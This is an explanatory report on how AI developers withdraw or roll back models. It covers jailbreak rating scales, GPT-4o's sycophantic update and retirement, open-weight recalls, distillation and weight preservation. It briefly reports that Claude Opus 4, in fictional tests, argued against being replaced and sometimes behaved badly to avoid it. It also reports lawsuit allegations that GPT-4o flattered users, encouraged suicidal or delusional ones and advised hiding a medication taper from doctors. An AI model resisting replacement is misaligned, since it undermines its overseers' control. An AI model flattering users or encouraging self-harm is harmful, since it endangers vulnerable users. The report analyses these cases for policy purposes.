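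In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it closely resembles Anthropic's draft and uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. It gives capability gain the most weight, using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This addresses a weakness of simply adding the scores, which could rate a well-known but almost useless jailbreak above an obscure one that gives experts a powerful new weapon. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain may still be harmful, but developers should handle it through their ordinary policies. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

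Software security gives some reasons to be cautious about such scores. For nearly two decades, companies have rated software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and many used the ratings to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from a newsletter for security professionals, cites research finding that ranking flaws by severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The scores left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what an attacker could reach through it. The US government has since stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on them.

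The jailbreak scales have a similar gap. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. In *Explained*, Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. To decide whether to reverse a release, a developer needs both the severity score and evidence of use. A high score is a reason to act before anyone is hurt, and evidence of criminal use can justify action even if the score is modest.

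Resilient Cyber also doubts that the public will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. For example, if Anthropic's tests are right that much weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 under Anthropic's own draft scale. That may be the correct rating, but an outside body would need to repeat the tests. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce reported attacks and try them on other companies' models.

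None of these scales sets a threshold for taking a model offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Starting mitigations at that point is far too late if the developer could have recognised the danger earlier. CNAS lists responses of increasing strength, which are patching the jailbreak, changing safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities and cutting off public access, but it doesn't match each response to a level of severity.

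### A decline that OpenAI accepted

Good evidence of a fault does not always lead to a rollback. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, it had measured a decline in factual accuracy and accepted it in exchange for shorter, less flattering answers.

The decline was probably real. The error rate rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64 if each were an independent coin toss. The measures probably overlap, so this overstates the evidence somewhat. Infobae reports that the score on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

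The cause was also in little doubt. OpenAI gave both versions the same tests, so a change in users or season could not explain the difference. OpenAI still had to decide whether the decline outweighed the improvement in style, and judged that it did not. The average answer had become about 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 characters to 2,970.

How this decision looks depends on the baseline. The update was still more accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers containing factual errors about 62% less often than the older GPT-5.5 Instant in a test of financial, medical and legal questions. Free users therefore still had a more accurate model than in the summer. But a developer that always compares an update with an old model can give up recent gains without ever reporting a decline. OpenAI avoided this by publishing the comparison with the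 version it replaced.

Accepting a few more factual errors for a better style is reasonable in everyday use, where people can check an answer or ask again. It is harder to justify in conversations about mental health, where one bad answer can do lasting damage. A test score alone can't show whether dangerous answers have become more common, so OpenAI should check live conversations and return to the earlier version if those answers have increased.

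OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update without publishing any measurement of the fault, yet kept the GPT-6 Luna update, for which it had measurements. The evidence that something had changed was at least as strong for Luna, but the possible harm seemed smaller.

### Matching the evidence to the harm

A developer should require less evidence when the possible harm is worse and harder to undo, and more when its response would burden users more. The table gives the mildest response that is adequate in each case. The misuse cases are ones in which attackers could not easily do the same with another tool.

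| Possible harm | Can it be undone? | Evidence reasonably required | Mildest adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irritating tone or needless refusals | Yes, easily | A clear difference from the old version, and signs that users mind | Fix it in the next update |
| More everyday factual errors | Usually, if users notice | A measured rise on the same tests, large enough to outweigh what the update improved | Disclose the decline and patch it; roll back if patching fails |
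| Encouragement of self-harm, delusions or stopping treatment | Often not | Several reproducible examples and signs that they are not isolated; no proof of injury | Roll back if the earlier version lacks the fault; otherwise restrict the affected uses while investigating |
| A narrow jailbreak that helps with serious cyberattacks | Only partly | A reproduced attack that other available tools cannot match | Patch it quickly and limit the capability to verified users until the patch works |
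| A broad jailbreak that could enable mass casualties or the collapse of vital services | No | One credible demonstration that the developer can reproduce, or cannot quickly rule out; no victims | Suspend public access immediately, then investigate |

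## How much of a release can be undone?

A developer can end access to a model it hosts, but the effects of earlier use remain. Stripe, a payments company with early access to Fable 5, used the model for a migration in a codebase of 50 million lines. The migration took a day instead of the two months or more a team would have needed, according to Infobae's *Microsoft prohíbe el uso de Claude Fable a sus empleados* (2026). Stripe still had the migrated code after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off. If the model had introduced subtle errors, engineers would have had to find them, perhaps by hand.

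A developer has even less control over what people have learned. An attacker who used a model to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw after the model is withdrawn, and a jailbreak that worked on one model may work on the next. The developer can only make this knowledge less useful, by helping to patch the flaw or blocking the jailbreak on other models.

Records help with both problems because they show who received what. Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. But Infobae reports that Microsoft's lawyers worried about confidential data being kept this way, so the company temporarily blocked its staff from using Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

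### Rolling back a hosted model

To roll back a hosted model, the developer needs a working copy of the earlier version. Storing the old weights costs little, but answering requests with them takes servers, and the developer has usually given most of those to the new model. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers. If the developer reloads them with the old version 50 at a time, and each batch takes half an hour, the rollback takes ten hours. Larger batches would be faster, but the remaining servers might not keep up with demand. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, partly for similar reasons.

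The developer then redirects traffic to the old version. Most users request a model by a general name, and a routing system selects which version handles the request. The developer can send 1% of requests to the old version, check that it responds normally, and then move the rest.

A complete shutdown is simpler because nothing has to take the model's place. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. By 9:59pm, API requests returned an error that directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, according to aicentral, in *Grounded*. Those four and a half hours include the time Anthropic took to decide what to do. The order covered only foreign nationals, but a developer has to know who its users are to cut off one group of them. Anthropic could not guarantee that it would block all foreign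 nationals and nobody else, so it shut out everyone.

Many customers use a model through another company's platform, which makes a release harder to undo. Anthropic itself operates its models on Microsoft's Foundry platform, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud run their own services and set their own dates for retiring Claude models. In an emergency, the developer needs these partners to act within hours, so it should settle with them before launch whether they are required to.

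Resellers can also drop a model early. GitHub removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from most of Copilot on 1 September 2026, three months before Anthropic planned to retire it (GitHub, 2026). GitHub suggested Sonnet 5 as a replacement but warned that administrators at some companies might have to enable it first, so staff there could find the replacement unavailable when they need it.

Some customers request one exact version of a model, such as the Sonnet 4.5 of 29 September 2025, because they have tested their software with it. A rollback that changes only the default version doesn't affect them. If the developer withdraws their version, it can either return an error, which stops their software, or substitute a model they have not tested. The substitute can also break their software. For example, Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any request that changes "temperature", a setting for how random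 the answers are, so software that relies on changing it fails on those models. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice to deal with such problems, but Fable 5's customers got no such notice period.

Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task causes more trouble than interrupting a chat, which the user can start again. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reported that Anthropic told developers existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new ones would use the customer's default model or Opus 4.8. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, an abrupt stop like this may leave some of the records in each place. The model's developer could instead let running tasks finish, which makes sense if the fault is an irritating tone but not if the agent might be attacking other systems. It could also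 hand the task to the older model, which may misunderstand the work or continue a bad plan.

The developer also has to deal with data the new model saved. A flattering model might have saved a note that a user's business plan is brilliant, and the older version will read that note in later conversations. Deleting every note from the affected period would fix this, but users would lose the useful ones too. The system prompt may also have changed, as it did when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's before rolling back the update. An instruction that corrects one version's flattery might make another version curt, so the developer should restore the old prompt along with the old model. Customers who rewrote their own prompts may have to do the same.

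### When the older version is worse

Rolling back a model can bring back faults that the developer has since fixed. In OpenAI's measurements of real use, for example, GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance more often than GPT-5.2 but gave unsafe help with self-harm less often. If the models themselves caused these differences, returning to GPT-5.2 would prevent about 20 cases of encouraged reliance per 100,000 responses and add 1.4 cases of unsafe help with self-harm. Considering only these two faults, the rollback would be worthwhile only if a case of unsafe help with self-harm was less than about 14 times as bad as a case of encouraged reliance.

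Sometimes the developer can keep the newer protections after a rollback. A filter that screens requests is separate from the model and can often run in front of an older one, although the developer needs to test the combination. The developer does lose any improvements that came from training the newer model.

Switching off Fable 5 involved a similar trade-off. Anthropic said tests had shown that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, but the shutdown moved users to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was less capable, so attackers had less to gain from it, but they may have found it easier to jailbreak. Judging whether the switch reduced misuse would require comparing both the models' safeguards and their capabilities.

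A rollback may achieve nothing if the earlier version has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't tell whether it does may have to withdraw one or more earlier versions as well.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page but not the copies on other people's computers. Those copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch them off, update them or count them. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions they recommend for hosted models "largely unenforceable" for open ones.

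In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, and Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The WizardLM team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, according to Android Authority. An employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested whether models could produce material such as violent content.

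Microsoft deleted the model too late to withdraw it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had put the largest version online before the deletion. It then tested the model itself, published the results as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, and continued to offer it.

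Microsoft had not checked whether WizardLM-2 was dangerous, and nobody had shown that it was. The largest version was also a retrained copy of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, so most of its abilities would have been available anyway. The failed recall therefore probably did little harm. But if the missing tests had revealed a serious danger, Microsoft would have had no better way to retrieve the copies.

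Runway, an AI company in New York, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, long after its release. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researchers had found links to sexual images of children in a database used to train Stable Diffusion. One of them, David Thiel, called for models that could still produce such images to be withdrawn. Another academic asked Runway why the model was still available, and the company took it down days later. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

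The removal mostly affected software that fetched the model from Runway's page. A Hugging Face user called dn6 explained that saved copies would still work and that people without one could point their software to another source. More than a year later, in November 2025, the page for Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* showed a download count of 2.36 million for one replacement copy. In September 2025, Hugging Face also still carried Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a version converted for Apple's own software, and the commercial host DeepInfra still let customers run *stable-diffusion-v1-5* on its servers.

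Hugging Face could have removed many of these copies itself. It had earlier flagged Runway's page over a possible ownership dispute with Stability AI and reserved the right to disable it. Removal by a large host makes a model harder for casual users to find, but determined users can move it to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models that recreate real people's likenesses. It gave uploaders a short time before removal, and users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Advance notice helps customers of a hosted model prepare, but with open weights it also gives people time to make copies.

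Users can also train their copies to stop refusing requests, and people openly share popular models altered in this way. It has also become common to adapt image generators for uses that their original developers might have blocked, as with the Civitai models. A developer can publish a safer version of an open model but can't make anyone switch, and people who want to misuse the model have the least reason to do so.

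The inability to recall downloaded weights becomes a bigger problem as open models improve. If Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 is right, anyone can download a model that develops browser exploits almost as often as Mythos does. If its developer, Zhipu, stopped offering the weights, people who already had them could still use the model to develop exploits.

### Stolen weights and copied behaviour

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer still controls its own service but not the stolen copy. As with open weights, it can ask websites to remove public copies. A thief who keeps the weights private is harder to stop, because the developer may not know about the theft and can't see how the thief uses the model. Shutting down the official service would not stop the thief from using the model, though honest users would lose access.

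Anthropic has tried to prepare for theft by instructing Claude not to treat people who hold stolen weights as its legitimate overseers. This instruction appears in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It might hinder an unskilled thief, but a skilled one could train the behaviour away.

A leak at one company can also force another to withdraw a model, even if the second company has kept its own weights secure. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers who use a leaked model to develop ways around the filters on a rival's more capable one. The rival can't fix the weaknesses fast enough, so it removes all access. It decides against keeping the model available to a few trusted customers because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

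Someone can also copy part of a model's behaviour without its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. The training set can be small. Microsoft built the 2023 version of WizardLM with Peking University, and according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*, they trained Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 synthetic examples of instructions and answers.

Fable 5 was public for about three days before Anthropic suspended it. Collecting 70,000 answers in that time would take about 16 requests a minute, which a simple program could manage. Training another model on that many answers, known as distillation, would probably pass on some of Fable 5's style and skills but far from all of its abilities. Fable 5 also had safeguards against distillation, and aicentral reports that it passed distillation requests to Opus 4.8. Suspending a model prevents further collection,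 and the developer's records may identify who collected answers earlier, but neither deletes a model already trained on them.

### Can the developer bring the model back?

A developer can reverse a withdrawal only if it still has the weights. Retraining from scratch would be expensive and produce a somewhat different model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat removing a model from the market and cutting power to its servers as separate steps from decommissioning it, which can include destroying the model's data and equipment. Destroying the model prevents later theft, but it also prevents the developer from restoring the model if it turns out to be safe or studying it if it doesn't. Storing the weights securely offline is usually better, unless the model is so dangerous that even a small chance of theft is unacceptable.

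In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four drawbacks of retiring models. Some users lose a model they value, and researchers lose access to models they could learn from. More speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Retirement also poses a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes behaved badly to avoid it when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes models will react less badly to retirement if it is less final.

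Anthropic called its promise to preserve model weights a small, low-cost first step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs but did not solve continued access to old models. Keeping a model available costs much more than storing it. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers since retiring it but has not promised to do the same for every model.

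Claude's constitution later added an exception to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, allowing deletion in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it. It also extended the promise by saying that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. The exception matters for withdrawals because a government that considered a model too dangerous might order its destruction.

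A suspended model may return on different terms even if its weights are preserved. Before the suspension, paid plans included Fable 5 without a special limit. When it returned, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it before paying extra, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* (2026).

### What a developer can stop

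The times below are rough estimates and assume that the developer has already decided to act.

| Type of access | What the developer can stop | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | All use | Minutes to hours | Changes the model made to the company's own systems |
| Hosted by the developer | All new requests | Hours for a shutdown; up to a day or more for a rollback | Answers, completed work, saved memories and known jailbreaks |
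| Hosted by a cloud partner | All new requests, once the partner acts | Hours if the partner is ready; longer if not | The same, plus any copy of the weights the partner holds |
| Weights shared under contract | Authorised use | Days to weeks, depending on the contract | Copies that a partner leaked or failed to delete |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Public copies on websites that cooperate | Days, though new copies may appear | Private and altered copies |
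| Distilled copies | Further collection of the original model's answers | Hours | Answers already collected and models trained on them |
| Open weights | Downloads from the developer's own page | Minutes | Every existing copy and every model built from one |

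## What makes developers reluctant to reverse a release?

OpenAI ran GPT-4o on servers it controlled, so it could have ended ChatGPT users' access to the model within hours. It removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it within days, then took another six months to remove it for good. Over that period, many users campaigned to keep the model, while a growing number of families blamed it for deaths.

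### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

After the April rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that the older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the new model. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that enterprise subscribers could still use the old models, and that OpenAI promised to notify software developers before removing any from the API.

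Users protested immediately, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also promised to warn users when and how a retirement would happen.

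On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that its newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, and paying users had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

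According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up for particular tasks. Older versions also stayed in the API, though on 17 February OpenAI removed the one that had tracked ChatGPT's version.

### What users lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some users had given the model a name and mourned it as a friend. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. That group is small, but the difference fits Lai's conclusion that taking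 away the choice helped turn private disappointment into a protest. OpenAI could probably have avoided some of the anger by giving notice.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag up to the end of March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of all posts clear enough to classify were mainly about moving to another model or service. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, so the percentages are approximate.

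Neither study shows how common such attachment was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts do show that users lost different things. A business that has built its routine around a model can adapt given time, but longer notice does much less for someone who has confided in the model for a year. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Nobody can know whether another model would have done the same, but he had good reason to value GPT-4o.

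Users can also become attached to a model because of its fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Users will defend a model that flatters them, whether or not it is good for them. The protest was therefore strong evidence that removing GPT-4o would hurt users, but much weaker evidence that they were better off with it.

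### What the lawsuits allege

According to Digital Trends, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 counted at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o and noted that other AI models were involved in some of the deaths it described. OpenAI faces more suits in total, with 18 or more in the coordinated California proceeding by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

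The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal or delusional users and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies responsibility. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, the company said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*.

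Raine died before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, so his death has no bearing on whether the company should have brought the model back, but two other cases do. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a suit by the family of Austin Gordon, who stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. He returned when OpenAI restored the old model, which, according to transcripts in the suit, generated a reply saying that it too had "felt the break". He later killed himself after GPT-4o generated what his family calls a "suicide lullaby".

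The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her to hide the taper from her doctors. She died on or about 12 February, a day before OpenAI retired the model. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. It also reports that the New York Times reviewed her chats and found she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. OpenAI said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. No court has ruled on the case.

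The chat records are good evidence of what the model wrote in these cases, though outsiders have mostly seen the parts that plaintiffs or journalists selected. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and in October Altman said that the model "was causing some users harm". But no court has found that GPT-4o caused a death or was legally defective.

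It is also unclear how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than the alternatives. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would have appeared in many cases even if it was no worse than other models. Direct comparisons are more informative. Digital Trends mentions a study from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o.

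The users' losses were a reason to give them notice, help them move and keep the model available temporarily, while the reported harms were a reason to stop offering it to new or vulnerable users and to set an end date. OpenAI partly followed this approach when it restored GPT-4o only for paying users in August and began sending some sensitive conversations to other models in September. But it based the length of the extension on how many people used GPT-4o, when it should have based it mainly on whether the model was still hurting them. The people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been those it put at most risk, and their steady use would have kept the model running.

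### Notice, revenue and rivals

If a developer handles a reversal like an ordinary retirement, the notice period it gives customers delays the reversal. Business customers kept GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for seven weeks after consumers lost it. This was reasonable if the danger came mainly from long personal conversations, which are less likely in a workplace tool, but a notice period would be a poor reason to keep a model that helped people attack hospitals. Contracts can include an exception for emergencies. Without one, a developer may have to choose between breaking its commitments to customers and leaving a dangerous model available.

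The revenue directly at stake was modest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions in August. If 500,000 people each paying $20 a month had all left, OpenAI, then valued at about $500 billion, would have lost $120 million a year, but most of them would probably have stayed.

People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that staff credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the share of users who returned each day or week had become a key measure of success at OpenAI. The update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 had done well in testing because users came back more often. The Times also found that the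 staff responsible for tone had called the update sycophantic, whereas OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. A company that judges its products by return visits will tend to see withdrawing a habit-forming model as a failure, even if some of the habits were harmful.

Competition adds to this pressure because users who lose a favourite model can go elsewhere. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over what he described as the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had faced. GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, according to the Times, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI made its newer models warmer that autumn. Competition can therefore weaken a reversal after it has happened, by giving the developer a reason to rebuild what it removed. OpenAI could in principle restore warmth without flattery, but it needs to test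 that it has done so.

### Withdrawal as an admission of fault

When a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, it gives its critics evidence that the model was unsafe. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair or withdrawal to prove negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from fixing problems. But California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not extend to strict liability claims over defective products. The families suing OpenAI in California allege defective design, so a lawyer could reasonably worry about how the company described GPT-4o's removal.

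In January, OpenAI publicly attributed GPT-4o's retirement to usage and better replacements. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also cited, in internal meetings, the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. If they were right, OpenAI withdrew the model partly because of a risk that its public explanation left out. No public evidence shows that fear of liability shaped the announcement or delayed the decision, and OpenAI may simply have wanted to spare users who were already upset.

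Waiting also carries legal risk. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families, argues that OpenAI knew of the danger and should have acted sooner. The longer a developer keeps a model available after learning of serious harm, the easier it is for a plaintiff to argue that the company should pay punitive damages as well as compensation. A developer that worries only about seeming to admit fault will therefore underestimate the legal risk of delay.

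### Standing by an earlier decision

Managers may also resist reversing a release because they approved it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested the idea in 1976 with 240 business students, who played a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students in each group that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked everyone to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

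Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9 million when their predecessor had chosen it. Divisions that had done well also received about $8 million or $9 million. Staw concluded that people invested more to justify their earlier decision.

Later research supports the pattern better than it supports this explanation. Some attempts to repeat the result failed, but a meta-analysis led by Dustin Sleesman in 2012 found that people responsible for the first decision did tend to commit more. Experiments by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2009 suggested that the extra money could come from preference rather than a need to save face, because people who choose an option usually liked it better to begin with. In a 1997 study of Californian banks, Staw and two colleagues reported that the banks were more willing to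 write off bad loans after senior managers had left.

Executives at an AI company who approved a model may want to justify their decision, or they may sincerely believe in the model and give too little weight to bad news. In either case, someone who did not approve the release would be a better judge of whether to end it.

However, OpenAI's record contains little sign of escalation. It rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update within days of launching it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 it also rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In August, after a single day of protest, it reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o. OpenAI reversed quickly when few people depended on the new version and slowly when many did, so users' losses and its interest in keeping those users explain the record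 better than escalation does.

### Makena and the limits of conditional approval

A developer may still face these pressures if it releases a model on the condition that later evidence confirms it is good enough to keep. American drug regulation has long used a similar arrangement, called accelerated approval, and the history of the drug Makena shows how it can fail.

Makena was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The placebo rate was unexpectedly high. The researchers had planned for 37%, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. A second trial, which the FDA required to confirm the benefit, enrolled 1,708 women between 2009 and 2018.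 Its results, announced in March 2019, showed almost no difference, with about 11% of women in each group giving birth before 35 weeks.

The drug stayed on sale for four more years, most of them taken up by argument and procedure. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. Makena's defenders argued that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help the Americans who needed it most. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year after the vote. The manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which the FDA granted in August 2021 and held in October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. In March 2023 the manufacturer offered to stop selling it after a wind-down period, but on 6 April the FDA ended the approval immediately.

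The condition attached to Makena's approval specified which trial to run but not what would happen to the drug if the trial failed, so sales continued while the two sides argued about what the failure meant. An AI developer that promises only to "review" a model after release also leaves undecided what will happen if the evidence is bad. The model's defenders can always argue, sometimes correctly, that the people in a study differ from its real users.

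The two cases differ in several ways. *Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes* explains that the FDA acted mainly because nobody had confirmed that Makena worked, though its long-term safety was also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o was accused of causing serious harm, which is a stronger reason to act while the evidence is disputed. Patients had no other approved drug for the purpose, whereas ChatGPT's users could move to GPT-5. The second Makena trial also took nine years to enroll enough women, far longer than a developer needs to compare two models. The FDA had to give the manufacturer a hearing, but OpenAI could switch off its own model without anyone's permission, so an AI developer that took four years to do so could not blame the procedure. However, no regulator requires an AI developer to run a second study.

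### Did OpenAI's promises make the retirement wrong?

Some users argued that OpenAI had promised them GPT-4o and should have kept its word. They had continued to build work and habits around the model after August because of what OpenAI told them.

But OpenAI's public promises did not extend to permanent access. Altman said in August that OpenAI would watch usage and give plenty of notice before removing the model, and in October that paying adults would keep it at least for now. One user claimed on OpenAI's forum, in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, that customer support had confirmed in writing in June 2025 that no existing models would be removed after GPT-5's release. If so, the user had a better case against the August removal, though a support agent's message is weak evidence of company policy.

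Defenders of a withdrawal can reply that every promise of access has a safety exception, even if unstated. A pharmacist who promises to keep a medicine in stock doesn't have to keep selling it after learning that it is contaminated. This argument is most persuasive when the model endangers people who don't use it. But even when the only people at risk are users who accept the risk, their consent is a weak reason to keep the model available if it has encouraged the delusion or dependence that makes them want it.

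An unstated exception is also easy to abuse, because a developer that wants to save money on an old model can call its removal a safety measure. OpenAI did not publicly rely on the exception. It presented GPT-4o's removal as an ordinary retirement, so users could fairly judge it by the promise of plenty of notice, and 15 days was not much. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of its o3 model. If safety was the reason for GPT-4o's shorter notice, OpenAI should have said so, and would then have had to explain why it waited until February. It might have answered that a sudden removal could endanger people who depended on GPT-4o. That would be a sensible reason to give short notice rather than none, but users needed to hear it to judge whether OpenAI had kept its word.

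The promises therefore affected what OpenAI owed its users when it removed GPT-4o, but they did not make the removal wrong. A developer that withdraws a model early for good reasons still owes the people who relied on it an honest explanation, help with moving their work, and a refund if they paid for that model in advance.

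## Do safety commitments made before release lead to withdrawal after it?

A developer's promise to withdraw a model is usually conditional. The developer commits to not releasing the model, or to no longer offering it, if the model has a certain dangerous capability and the developer lacks a certain safeguard. Safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments. So far, these commitments have influenced what developers build before a release much more than what they withdraw afterwards. As far as the public record shows, no developer has yet reversed a release because its own framework required it.

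### Why decide in advance?

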